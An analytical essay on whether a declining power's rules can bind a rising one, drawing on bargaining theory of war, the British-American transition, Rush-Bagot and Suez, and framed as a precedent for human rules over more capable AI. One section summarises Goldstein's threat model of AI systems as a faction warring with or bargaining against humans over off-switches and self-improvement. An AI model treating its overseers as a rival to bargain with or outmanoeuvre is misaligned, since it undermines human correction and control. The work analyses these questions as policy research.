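In the most useful defence of institutions, Robert Jervis conceded that they could not stop a major power once its leaders had decided to break the rules, but argued that they could influence leaders earlier by changing what they wanted and were able to do. Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Because earlier leaders never built these weapons, German leaders in a later crisis would not have them to use. Similarly, lower tariffs under GATT increased trade, which created more domestic support for trade and prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization.

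This defence gives Ikenberry only limited support. Jervis thought the United States was powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence, which he said was partly why he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry. His German example also concerns a state that accepted limits while it was weak, so it is not evidence that a hegemon restrains itself. It may still encourage anyone who hopes to restrain a rising party, since limits on that party's capabilities can still matter after it has become strong.

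Schweller proposed a way to test whether institutions slowly change what states want. If they do, states should depart from the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon declines. If states depart from them more often, the institutions mostly reflected the hegemon's power. The test requires a hegemon that is clearly in decline, and the United States was not in 2002.

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the authorisation of the United Nations Security Council and against the wishes of France and Germany, both NATO allies. Membership of the two institutions gave those governments a chance to object, but not a veto that Washington would respect. The invasion and later American withdrawals from international bodies raise doubt about how firmly such institutions ever bound the United States.

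Ikenberry gave a partial reply in his book, where he warned that American leaders who resented the restraints of institutions should remember that these restraints had made American power durable and acceptable. On this reading, a hegemon can ignore the rules but loses support when it does. That is a plausible claim about what prudent leaders should do, but it is weaker than the claim that institutions will hold them back. In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) re-examined the argument in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and the Trump administration's attacks on the post-war order, and conceded that his early account of continuity after 1989 had been too strong.

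China is a harder problem for the theory than Iraq, because it is the rising party in the transition the theory is supposed to cover. China is not a democracy, so by Ikenberry's own reasoning its commitments should be less binding than those of America's allies. Glaser (2019) makes a related criticism of the idea of a liberal international order, which is that it concentrates on how members treat one another and neglects their dealings with states outside the order. Ikenberry argued in a 2008 essay on China's rise that the order was easy to join and hard to overturn, and that China had profited from it. This gives China a reason to keep the rules that benefit it, but not necessarily those that restrain it.

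In *Why American Power Endures*, Ikenberry (2022) denied that the American-led order was in decline. If he is right, the United States has not yet had to rely on institutions to protect its interests after its power fades, which is the benefit a hegemon expects in return for restraining itself. Nobody can yet say whether its restraint was worthwhile.

### When foreign leaders adopt the hegemon's norms

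Other states might also keep a declining hegemon's rules because their leaders have come to believe in them. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, called this process *socialisation*. In the numerical example above, the other states gained 3 by breaking the rules once they were strong. They would still keep the rules if their leaders counted the breach itself as a loss of more than 3.

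Ikenberry and Kupchan describe three ways a hegemon's norms can spread. It may persuade foreign leaders directly, through diplomacy, education and cultural exchange. It may first use threats or aid to change their policies. The leaders then look for principles that justify the new policies to voters and to themselves. Or it may occupy a country and rebuild its institutions, and a new generation of leaders gets used to them.

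They expect this to work only when the hegemon is trying to reshape international order and war or crisis has discredited the old leaders of other states. Those who govern must also accept the new norms, since popular enthusiasm alone changes little. Persuasion usually needs to be backed by coercion or material reward.

Wilson's failure in 1919 illustrates all three conditions. Crowds in France and Britain welcomed him as a hero, but victory had strengthened the conservatives who governed both countries, and he offered them no economic or military help. Both governments agreed to the League of Nations but rejected much of the rest of his programme, including low German reparations.

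American officials were more successful after 1945, although their first attempt went badly. They lent Britain money on condition that it loosen its controls on trade and currency, which drained its reserves so quickly that it had to stop converting pounds into dollars within weeks. The Marshall Plan then linked American ideas about open trade with aid and rapid growth, which made those ideas more attractive to European politicians. The Americans also compromised, accepting exceptions that let European governments protect employment and social welfare. In Japan the occupiers drafted a new constitution and cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to 10 per cent. Ikenberry and Kupchan admit that Japan and Germany might have reformed without the occupation.

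Their colonial cases are India, where Britain changed the beliefs of an elite, and Egypt, where it mostly did not. In India the British introduced English-language schooling, British-style courts and three universities. These produced a class of lawyers, officials and teachers who owed their careers to British institutions and came to share many British political ideas. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, governed through the existing landlords and merchants, and opposed the expansion of universities. When cooperation with these local elites failed, Britain had to rely more on force. The number of British officials in Egypt rose from 286 in 1896 to 662 in 1906, and the authorities hired about fifty thousand informants in the villages.

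These cases are better evidence of how norms take hold than of how long they last. Ikenberry and Kupchan note that socialisation should be easiest to detect when a hegemon is declining, because its material power can then no longer explain why others comply. But they chose to study the early years of each relationship, and call their cases "plausibility probes". Leaders who believe in a norm are also hard to distinguish from those who profess it because it is useful.

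Even when others sincerely believe in the ideas a dominant state promotes, their belief may not help that state. The United States spent decades urging Europeans to give up their empires, and Europeans then criticized it when it intervened in poorer countries in the 1960s and 1970s. Britain fared worse in India, where the English-educated class that had helped it govern later led the movement against its rule. Its members appealed to the ideas of justice and representative government that Britain had taught, and those ideas outlasted British power there.

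## When does a coming shift in power defeat an agreement?

A declining state that accepts limits on its power has to hope that other states will keep the rules after they overtake it. If it doubts this, it may use its strength while it still can, in the extreme case by starting a war. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when that choice makes sense, and their work also shows how much a rule would have to do to prevent it.

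Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when war destroys lives and property. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would settle. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would destroy 10 worth of value for each. Fighting is then worth 40 to each state, and both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 40. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show why they could not agree on such a division, not only that one of them expected to gain from fighting.

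Fearon found two main explanations. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and each has reason to exaggerate, so they may misjudge what the other would accept. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later be able to break it to its own advantage. A shift in power creates such a problem. The rising side can promise to keep today's terms, but no higher authority can hold it to its word. Once it is stronger it can demand more, and the declining side will give in rather than fight a war it would probably lose.

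In Fearon's model, war can start without malice or misunderstanding. Each side knows the other's motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid the costs of war. The declining side attacks even if it expects no attack itself, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

Fearon's main example is the First World War. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In his account, this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war. He doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

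### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods and care equally about both. A war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a first-period war takes the whole prize in both periods. The declining side would win such a war with probability 0.7, so its expected payoff from fighting now is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.3$.

To keep the peace, the rising side can give up at most the entire first prize, which is worth 1. The division of the second prize will depend on who is stronger by then. If the declining side's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, a war over the second prize would be worth only $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ to it. If the rising side sets the later terms, as in Fearon's model, it will offer 0.1, and the declining side will accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining side, so it fights at once. If its later chance were 0.5,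 it could expect 0.4 in the second period. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4, and it would not fight.

The war in the first case is bad for the rising side too, which gets only $0.3 \times 2 - 0.1 = 0.5$ from it. If the rising side could bind itself to leave the declining side 0.3 of the second prize, the declining side would do as well from peace as from war, and the rising side would get 0.7. The rising side therefore has good reason to want a binding rule in the first period, but in the second it will want to be free of the rule, because its power alone would let it keep 0.9.

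An institution could prevent this war only through a rule that keeps the declining side's later share at 0.3, when power alone would give it 0.1. The rising side would gain 0.2 by breaking the rule, so it will comply if it would also lose at least that much. The declining side can't impose this loss by fighting, because the 0.1 already reflects its ability to fight. The loss has to come from another source, such as other states refusing to deal with a rule-breaker, or the collapse of a regime that the rising side finds useful.

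| Declining side's later chance of winning | Its later share from power alone | The most it can get from peace | Its choice now | Gap a rule must fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Peace | None |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | War | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | War | 0.3 |

The gap also depends on who sets the later terms. Suppose the declining side could make a final offer in the second period, and the rising side had to accept it or fight. With a 0.8 chance of winning, the rising side would get $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ from war, so the declining side could offer it 0.7 and keep 0.3. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to the declining side, exactly as much as war. A rule that gave the weaker party control over proposals, or a veto over changes, might therefore be just enough to preserve the agreement, if the stronger party respected the rule.

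That would no longer work if the declining side's later chance of winning were only 0.1. War would give the rising side 0.8, so a final offer could leave the declining side with at most 0.2. To guarantee the declining side 0.3, a rule would have to make the rising side accept less than it could take by force. People who hope human rules will bind far more capable AI systems usually want this more demanding kind of rule.

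### How large a shift is too large?

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gave a general condition for such breakdowns. Suppose the two sides divide a prize of 1 in every period, forever. Let $B$ be the total value of these prizes and $\delta$ the weight each side gives the next period relative to the present one. Let $D$ be what the declining side could secure by fighting now, $R$ what the rising side could secure by fighting now, and $R'$ what the rising side could secure by fighting one period later.

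The rising side will never accept less than $R'$ in the next period, because it could fight and get that much. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore the whole present prize plus what would be left over later, or $1 + \delta(B - R')$. If $D$ is larger than this, the declining side fights. Since $1 + \delta B = B$, the condition for a breakdown becomes

$$\delta R' - R > B - (R + D).$$

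The left-hand side is how much the rising party's position improves over one period. The right-hand side is the total to be divided minus what the two parties could secure by fighting, which is the amount war would waste. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than that amount.

Powell also applied the condition to preventive war between very patient states. A declining state whose chance of winning is about to fall by $\Delta$ fights when $\Delta(1-d) > d$, where $d$ is the fraction of all future benefits that war destroys. A fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a fifth of those benefits, but no fall is large enough if it would destroy half.

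In Powell's model, the declining side makes the offers, which favours peace. In Fearon's, the rising side makes them, and if the states are patient enough, even a small permanent shift leads to war, because one period of generous terms cannot make up for worse terms in every later period. A right to set the agenda could therefore help a declining party a great deal, but only if the party kept that right after losing its strength.

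The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of all benefits, a fall from 0.7 to 0.2 in a single period would cause a breakdown. Five falls of 0.1 would not meet the condition at any step, and the rising side could keep offering enough to avoid war.

Sometimes a concession shifts power towards the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and a war followed that both governments had wanted to avoid. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call the general problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king whose payments to Danish invaders led them to demand more.

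But a series of short-term deals can sometimes avoid war where a long-term promise would fail. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which the weaker side gives up territory slice by slice and never fights, as long as each slice changes the balance of power only slightly. War in this model requires a sudden jump in one side's power, as when it gains a mountain pass. Each agreement prevents a war, but the weaker side keeps losing territory because no agreement protects what the previous one left it.

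The rising side can also give up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets "compensation" in European diplomacy this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. Such a transfer is more convincing than a promise because a state cannot easily use a province it no longer holds.

### Power in law and power in fact

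The example so far has considered only whether the rule holds the declining side's share at 0.3. In practice, the stronger party may leave a rule in place and recover what it lost by other means. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explain this by distinguishing *de jure* power, which political institutions assign, from *de facto* power, which a group has through wealth, weapons or organisation. For example, citizens may have the *de jure* power to vote while another group has the *de facto* power to frighten them away from the polls.

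In an earlier version, *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, the two groups are landowners and workers, who are in conflict over whether workers can sell their labour freely. Democracy gives the workers legal power, but it also gives the landowners more reason to spend money on lobbying or paramilitary forces, which may cancel some or all of the workers' gain. Suppose control over labour is worth 10 a year to the landowners. They used to have it for nothing, and under democracy they must spend 4 a year to keep it. They will spend the 4, so democracy costs them money without giving the workers the freedom it was supposed to bring. Acemoglu and Robinson call this outcome "captured democracy".

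Their historical examples include the American South. *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, also uses it to show how economic institutions can persist when political ones change. After the Civil War, the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying the vote because of race. Federal troops stopped protecting Southern state governments in 1877, and white Southerners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most Black citizens from voting. The amendment stayed in the Constitution, but Congress did not enforce it effectively across the South until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

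Where the federal government did enforce the law, it seems to have made a lasting difference. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) compares places by the presence of federal troops and offices of the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency that assisted former slaves. Black Southerners made greater social and economic advances where enforcement was stronger, and the effects lasted at least until the early twentieth century, though they were weaker in cotton-plantation areas. The paper suggests this happened because Black political power raised local property taxes, which paid for more Black schooling. The army and the Bureau did not choose their locations at random, so enforcement may not explain the whole difference. But the finding suggests that even a few years of power can give people things they keep after losing it, such as an education.

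A rule that preserves a declining party's legal authority may therefore be worth very little to that party. Human officials could keep the formal right to approve every important decision by an AI system and still depend on that system for all the information they use to decide.

### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power that can reason strategically and whose goals conflict with human goals. They could fight a war even without a government of their own, as a faction within existing states. He accepts that both sides would usually do better to bargain, but argues that the two obstacles Fearon identified would be unusually large.

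Disagreement about who would win a war is one obstacle to an agreement. Humans and AI systems would have no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to turn an AI system's test scores into a chance of victory. Humans might also be overconfident because they were used to thinking of AI as a docile tool. Suppose humans put their own chance of winning at 0.9, the AI systems put theirs at 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1. Humans would expect $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ from war and the AI systems $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. These add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole prize, so no division of it could give both sides as much as they expect from war.

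The other obstacle is the commitment problem. Goldstein expects AI to gain power as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps faster once AI systems help to improve AI. He worries most about sudden gains, citing cases in which larger models could suddenly do tasks that smaller ones could not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because by his own argument a jump in test scores need not mean a jump in the chance of winning a war. But under Powell's condition, even steady growth in AI's power would be enough to create a commitment problem if it were fast compared with the pace at which the two sides could renegotiate.

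Goldstein adds that the most important bargains would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. He sees no obvious compromise, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power. Fearon's model of territorial slices suggests that small steps might be tolerable, but humans would need to know how much power each step transferred, and so would again face the problem of measuring it.

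Even if war broke out, both sides might want to limit it. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit wars by recognising conspicuous boundaries, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, which he called *focal points*. Each side observes the limit because it expects the other to do so. But AI systems might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and AI data centres might stand inside human cities. This asymmetry would also make it hard to play tit for tat, because each side must be able to answer a move with a comparable one.

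Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. To reduce disagreement, he recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and AI systems that analyse information as humans do. To slow the shift in power, he would cap the growth of capabilities and limit the use of AI to improve AI. To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian from military AI, or even giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He would also make peace more valuable through trade, supported by property and contract rights for AI. Finally, he would give AI systems a place in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight one another.

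Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein also wants AI systems to think very differently from one another, so that they would struggle to combine against humans, but systems that all reasoned like humans would be less varied. Better measurement helps when war would result from a misjudgement, but it may make war more likely when the problem is commitment. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Humans who learned exactly how fast they were losing power might likewise become more willing to act at once.

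The cap on capabilities most directly addresses the commitment problem. In the two-period example, slowing the shift to leave the declining side with a later chance of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would close the gap without any rule for dividing the second prize. Humans could impose a cap while they were stronger, without trusting AI systems to keep a promise, but they would have to trust one another to observe the cap.

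Goldstein excludes AI systems that are "dramatically stronger than humans". He compares humans facing them to ants whose hill somebody steps on, and says that strategic models do not apply to this case because the stronger side would lose almost nothing in a conflict. His paper is therefore about a stage before human rules would have to bind a superior party, and nobody knows how long that stage would last. If AI systems passed through it in a few months, there would be little time to build the trade, territory or shared institutions that he recommends. And if humans later had no chance of winning a conflict, they would get nothing in the second period through power alone, and the entire 0.3 would have to come from the rule.

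## What survived the passage of power from Britain to the United States?

A declining power that expects worse terms later has a motive to fight while it can still win. Britain was in that position with the United States for decades, and some of its leaders knew it. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, reflected that Britain could have reduced American power to "manageable proportions" by intervening in the Civil War, and that a nation does not get such a chance twice. The political scientist Graham Allison quotes him in Cato Unbound's *The Future of U.S.-China Relations Begins at Home* (2018).

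Britain passed up the chance, and the two countries have not fought each other since 1815. They shared a language and much of their law, and eventually had the same enemies. If British rules did not bind the United States under these conditions, the argument that lasting institutions show human rules could bind more capable AI loses its most favourable case.

### How large the shift was, and when it came

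The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output overtook Britain's in the early 1870s and was 2.3 times as large by 1913 and more than four times as large by 1950. If the rest of the British Empire is included, British and American output were roughly equal in 1913. Sea power shifted later. In 1889 Britain set out to keep a fleet equal to the next two navies combined, but in 1922 it accepted equality with the United States in battleship tonnage, and during the Second World War the American fleet grew far larger than Britain's. In finance, Americans owed foreigners more than they were owed until the First World War, when Britain and its allies borrowed heavily in New York.

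Power shifted slowly, which helps explain why Britain did not fight. The American share of the two countries' combined output rose from about half in 1870 to 70 per cent in 1913, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Output is only a rough guide to who would win a war, but these figures show nothing like the sudden fall in power that makes fighting rational in Powell's model. The Civil War was an exception to this gradual pace, because a Southern victory would have suddenly split the United States.

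The spread of dates also makes it hard to say how long a British rule outlasted British power. The gold standard ended about sixty years after Britain lost its lead in output, but only nine years after it conceded naval equality. The economist Brad DeLong dates British hegemony from 1870, and calls Britain predominant but not hegemonic before then (*A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*). On that dating, Britain became a hegemon just as the American economy was overtaking its own.

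| Rule or practice | What became of it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | Britain left it in 1931 | Dead |
| Sterling as the main reserve currency | The dollar overtook it for good in the 1950s | Dead |
| Most-favoured-nation trade | Britain dropped free trade in 1932; the clause became the basis of GATT in 1947 | Rewritten |
| Imperial preference | GATT froze it in 1947; Britain gave it up in the 1970s | Dead |
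| Free navigation of the high seas | The US Navy took over most of the work of upholding it | Kept |
| Three-mile territorial waters | A 1982 convention allows twelve miles | Rewritten |
| Rights of neutral shipping in war | Both countries overrode them in the world wars | Rewritten |
| Joint control of any Central American canal | A 1901 treaty let the United States control it alone | Rewritten |
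| Limits on Great Lakes warships | Still in force, with looser terms | Kept |
| Telegraph and postal unions | Still running; Britain helped found only the postal union | Kept |

### Gold and sterling

Under the gold standard, a government fixed its currency's value in gold and exchanged notes for gold on demand. The pound and the dollar each bought a fixed weight of gold, so a pound was worth about \$4.87. When gold flowed out of London, the Bank of England raised interest rates to attract it back, which also reduced spending and employment in Britain.

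Britain stopped operating the gold standard normally in 1914 and restored it in 1925 at the old rate, although British prices had risen too far for exporters to compete comfortably. In the summer of 1931, bank failures in Austria and Germany led foreigners to withdraw money from London. Britain used up emergency loans from New York and Paris within weeks and left the gold standard on 21 September. About two dozen countries followed. Britain gave up the rule because keeping it had become too costly, not because the United States had overturned it.

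In 1944, 44 governments negotiated the replacement at Bretton Woods, and it mostly followed American wishes. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, wanted a new international currency and charges on countries that ran persistent trade surpluses. The United States expected to run such surpluses and refused. Under the final agreement, other currencies had fixed but adjustable values in dollars, and foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold.

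Sterling took much longer to lose its place as a reserve currency, which governments hold to pay debts abroad and support their own money. The economic historians Barry Eichengreen and Marc Flandreau found that the dollar overtook sterling in the mid-1920s, but that sterling regained the lead in the 1930s. After 1945 sterling still made up more than half of the world's foreign-exchange reserves, and the dollar did not overtake it for good until the mid-1950s.

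Much of sterling's long survival came from its holders' lack of choice, although it resembles the persistence of useful arrangements that Keohane describes. India, Egypt and other countries had supplied Britain during the war in return for sterling that Britain would not let them freely change into dollars. The devaluations of 1949 and 1967 then cut the dollar value of their holdings by 30 and 14 per cent. By 1968 Britain had to guarantee the dollar value of most official sterling holdings to stop governments from selling them, and other central banks backed the guarantee with a \$2 billion credit. Sterling had kept its role, but its holders had been poorly protected and the role had become a liability for Britain.

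### Trade

Britain repealed its tariffs on imported grain in 1846 and then opened its market to most goods without requiring other countries to do the same. Its 1860 treaty with France helped spread the *most-favoured-nation* clause, under which a country gives its treaty partner any lower tariff it gives another country.

In 1932, two years after the United States raised its own tariffs, Britain abandoned free trade and adopted imperial preference, which gave members of the empire lower tariffs than outsiders. Imperial preference was therefore a defensive measure by a declining Britain, and Americans objected to it because it put their exporters at a disadvantage in some of the world's largest markets.

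Lend-Lease, the wartime programme under which the United States supplied its allies without immediate payment, helped Washington press this objection. Article VII of the 1942 agreement with Britain committed both countries to work towards ending discrimination in trade, although President Roosevelt assured Churchill that ending preference was not a condition of aid. The \$3.75 billion loan that Congress approved in 1946 put more pressure on Britain.

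Imperial preference survived American opposition. GATT let Britain keep its existing preferences as long as it did not widen them. By then the United States wanted British help in rebuilding Europe and resisting the Soviet Union, and would not risk a break with Britain over the preferences. General tariff cuts and inflation gradually reduced their value, and Britain gave up the rest after joining the European Economic Community in 1973. The weaker country kept its rule for a quarter of a century because the stronger one needed its cooperation elsewhere.

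The United States adopted the most-favoured-nation clause in its unconditional form in the 1920s and later made it the first article of GATT. Britain had championed the principle earlier and then departed from it. The principle survived because the United States, the new leading exporter, had come to want it too.

### The years when nobody led

Thirteen years passed between the collapse of the British monetary system and the creation of the American one. Kindleberger's explanation of the Depression concerns this gap. As his former student DeLong summarises it, Britain had become too weak to stabilise the world economy, and the United States was too inward-looking to take over.

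The record gives Kindleberger a good deal of support. American lending abroad fell in 1928 as money went into the New York stock market, and the 1930 tariff made it harder for debtors to earn dollars. When Austria's largest bank failed in 1931, the Bank of England could offer only a small loan, a week at a time. When governments met in London in 1933 to stabilise their currencies, Roosevelt rejected the plan.

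Eichengreen disagreed about the cause, arguing in *Golden Fetters* (1992) that the pre-war gold standard had depended on cooperation among several central banks, so the loss of British leadership could not alone explain the collapse. He also blamed the gold standard's rules, because governments that defended their currencies' gold value had to raise interest rates in a slump, and countries tended to recover sooner after they left gold. If he is right, part of the trouble was that a rule from the era of British leadership had survived too long.

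Either account makes it hard to call the passage of power smooth. Skidelsky (2026) objects in *What comes after America's retreat?* that this description leaves out the two world wars, which fatally weakened Britain. Britain and the United States did not fight each other, but the transition took place amid the most destructive wars in history. The new order also owed much to those wars, because by 1945 Britain needed American money and so had little room to refuse American terms.

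### Rules at sea, by wire and by post

The Declaration of Paris, which Britain and six other powers signed in 1856, banned the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade and protected most neutral goods at sea. The United States declined to sign because it wanted stronger protection for private property. In the First World War, Britain stretched the rules on neutral goods to blockade Germany. The United States protested while it was neutral, then helped tighten the blockade after entering the war. Both countries wanted weaker neutral rights when they were fighting than when they were neutral.

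Free navigation in peacetime fared better, because the United States had become a trading country with a large navy, and such countries gain from it. The three-mile limit on territorial waters, which had kept most of the sea open to British ships, did not last. In 1945 the United States claimed the resources of the seabed off its coast, and other states soon made wider claims. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention allows territorial waters of twelve miles. The United States has never ratified the convention but follows most of its rules on navigation.

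The telegraph and postal unions are poor evidence that a hegemon's rules outlast its dominance. Continental governments founded the telegraph union in 1865 without Britain, where private companies ran the telegraphs. Britain joined in 1871. Britain and the United States both helped found the postal union in 1874, but the United States stayed outside the telegraph union until the 1930s. Nearly every member gains from these bodies, whichever country is dominant, but a strong member could still change the terms. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the postal union, and it stayed after the other members let it set its own charges for incoming packages.

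### Warships on the Great Lakes

The Rush-Bagot agreement of 1817 looks like a better precedent. It limits warships on the lakes between the United States and Canada, and it has lasted more than two centuries, even as the United States became a superpower.

During the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build ships on Lake Ontario. Stacey (1996), in *The Undefended Border*, reports that the British ended the war with a ship there more powerful than Nelson's *Victory*, while the Americans were building two that would have been the largest in the world. In 1816 the US secretary of state, James Monroe, proposed a limit. Britain accepted, and the two governments exchanged notes in April 1817.

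The *Rush-Bagot Agreement*, which the Government of Canada publishes, allows each side one vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel may exceed 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound cannon. The parties had to dismantle their other warships on the lakes and promised to build no more there. Either party may leave on six months' notice.

These terms favoured the Americans, who had more people and resources near the lakes and so would have the advantage if neither side prepared for war. The British commander on the lakes protested for this reason. The United States had also proposed disarming the border in 1782 and 1794, and Stacey thinks that Canada would have fallen within weeks in 1812 if Britain had agreed. He guesses that Britain agreed in 1817 because it wanted to save money and doubted it could win another shipbuilding race.

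Both sides soon exceeded the limits. Britain commissioned gunboats in 1838, when American sympathisers were raiding Canada to support a rebellion there. In the 1840s the United States built an iron gunboat of nearly 600 tons. The agreement did not cover forts, and the two sides built more of them along the border in the following half-century than at any other time.

The agreement came closest to ending in 1864, when Confederate soldiers crossed from Canada and raided St Albans, Vermont, and the United States gave notice that it would withdraw. It cancelled the notice before the six-month notice period ended. The exit clause probably helped, since the delay allowed time for anger to subside.

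British naval power protected Canada during these decades because an American invasion would have put New York and Boston at risk. Between 1816 and 1829 Congress voted more than \$8 million for fortifications and spent only about \$200,000 of it on the Canadian border. The rest went mainly to the Atlantic coast, where the Royal Navy could attack.

In an 1871 treaty, Britain agreed to arbitrate American claims over Confederate warships fitted out in British ports. Its troops left Quebec the same year, and the border forts then fell into disuse. Stacey argues that this happened because there was "no longer any serious international disagreement", and he points out that the treaty did not mention armaments. On his account, the Rush-Bagot limits did little to disarm the border.

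In the twentieth century, the United States and Canada loosened the limits by consent. During the Second World War they let each other build and arm ocean-going warships on the lakes, and in 1946 they agreed that either could station training vessels there if it gave the other full information in advance. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Coast Guard wanted machine guns on its patrol boats. The State Department wrote to the Coast Guard that the agreement did not require Canada's consent, but the department insisted on notifying and consulting Canada first. The U.S. government's *Pro Memoria* (2003) records both governments' view that the agreement did not cover lightly armed police vessels. The Coast Guard promised to keep the guns dismantled and stowed while in Canadian waters.

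The agreement gave Canada modest protection, but it did influence American conduct. The State Department accepted the Coast Guard's legal case for arming its boats, but still made it wait until Canada had been consulted. Domestic opposition could achieve more. MarineLink reported that in 2006 the Coast Guard suspended machine-gun practice on the lakes while it held public hearings on 34 proposed firing zones, then dropped the plan that December.

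Scholars disagree about why the wider security relationship between Canada and the United States has been so stable. McManus (2009), in *Stability and Flexibility*, questions the theory that Canada balanced American influence first with the British Empire and later with NATO, because outside powers have had little influence in North America since 1871. He also doubts that geography alone explains the stability, although it gave the United States a reason to defend Canada in the Second World War and the Cold War. He gives more weight to consultation and to the agreement's ability to adapt.

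British naval power best explains American caution before 1871. Since then the United States has had little to gain from breaking the agreement, because it hasn't needed a fleet on the lakes to overpower Canada and hasn't seriously wanted to overpower it. The six-month delay and the habit of consultation came from law. The agreement is a weaker precedent for human rules over more capable AI than its age suggests, because it has required the stronger party to give up almost nothing it wanted.

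The agreement may face a harder test. In August 2026, trade talks between the United States and Canada collapsed, the United States put 50 per cent tariffs on about \$20 billion of Canadian goods, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America", according to Anadolu's *In 5 questions*. The order doesn't concern warships, but goodwill has sustained the agreement more than any means of enforcing it.

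### Did likeness keep the peace?

Kori Schake's *Safe Passage* (2017) traces the British-American transition through nine crises and points of tension, from the Monroe Doctrine of 1823 to the Second World War. According to the Hoover Institution's summary (2017), this was history's only peaceful hegemonic transition, but the United States gradually changed the rules Britain had made. Schake attributes the peace to the two countries' sense that they were becoming alike when they were near equals, as Britain extended the vote and the United States acquired colonies.

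Britain's concessions in the Americas show how the rules changed. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit a boundary dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and threatened war. Britain agreed, and in doing so accepted an American right to intervene in the hemisphere's disputes, although the tribunal later awarded Britain most of the disputed land. An 1850 treaty had barred Britain and the United States from exclusive control over a canal through Central America. In 1901 Britain agreed to replace that treaty, leaving the United States free to build and fortify the Panama Canal alone.

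In return, the United States promised Britain that ships of all nations would pay equal tolls. Congress broke that promise in 1912 by exempting American ships that sailed between American ports. Britain could not force a change, but President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914. He argued that the country was too powerful and self-respecting to read its promises however it liked. He also wanted British support for his policy in Mexico. Still, the rule restrained the United States at some cost after it had become the stronger party, which Rush-Bagot has seldom done.

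Allison accepts that shared culture mattered but thinks Britain gave way mainly because it feared Germany and Russia more than the United States. The Admiralty concluded that Britain could not risk a war with the United States while European fleets threatened it at home and Canada was exposed. His argument explains the timing better than shared culture does, because the two countries already shared a language in 1812, when they fought, and in 1861, when they nearly did. Britain also settled its differences with Japan in 1902 and Russia in 1907, though neither was culturally much like Britain.

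The 1920s offer some evidence that similarity between Britain and the United States helped keep the peace. Even after Germany had lost its fleet, neither government seriously considered war when they quarrelled over cruisers. But exhaustion and debt may explain British restraint equally well. Similarity probably made Britain's earlier concessions easier to defend in public, even if fear of Germany made them necessary. In either case, Britain kept the peace by letting the United States change the rules.

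### Suez

By 1956 Britain could no longer fight a medium-sized war against American wishes. That July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which the British government was the largest shareholder. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, then sent in their own forces on the pretext of separating the two sides.

President Eisenhower opposed the invasion and used Britain's money troubles to end it. The Bank of England was spending its dollars to hold the pound at \$2.80, and lost about \$279 million of reserves in November. Britain wanted to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, but the United States would not support a loan until British troops were leaving. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and agreed to withdraw in early December. A week later the Fund approved \$1.3 billion.

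Britain had helped design the Fund and was its second-largest member, but membership did not protect it from the largest, the United States. Sterling's role as a reserve currency made Britain's position worse, because a fall in the pound would have angered the many governments that held it. The Fund did not strictly force Britain to withdraw from Suez, since Britain could have let the pound fall and carried on, but its leaders judged that the damage would be too great.

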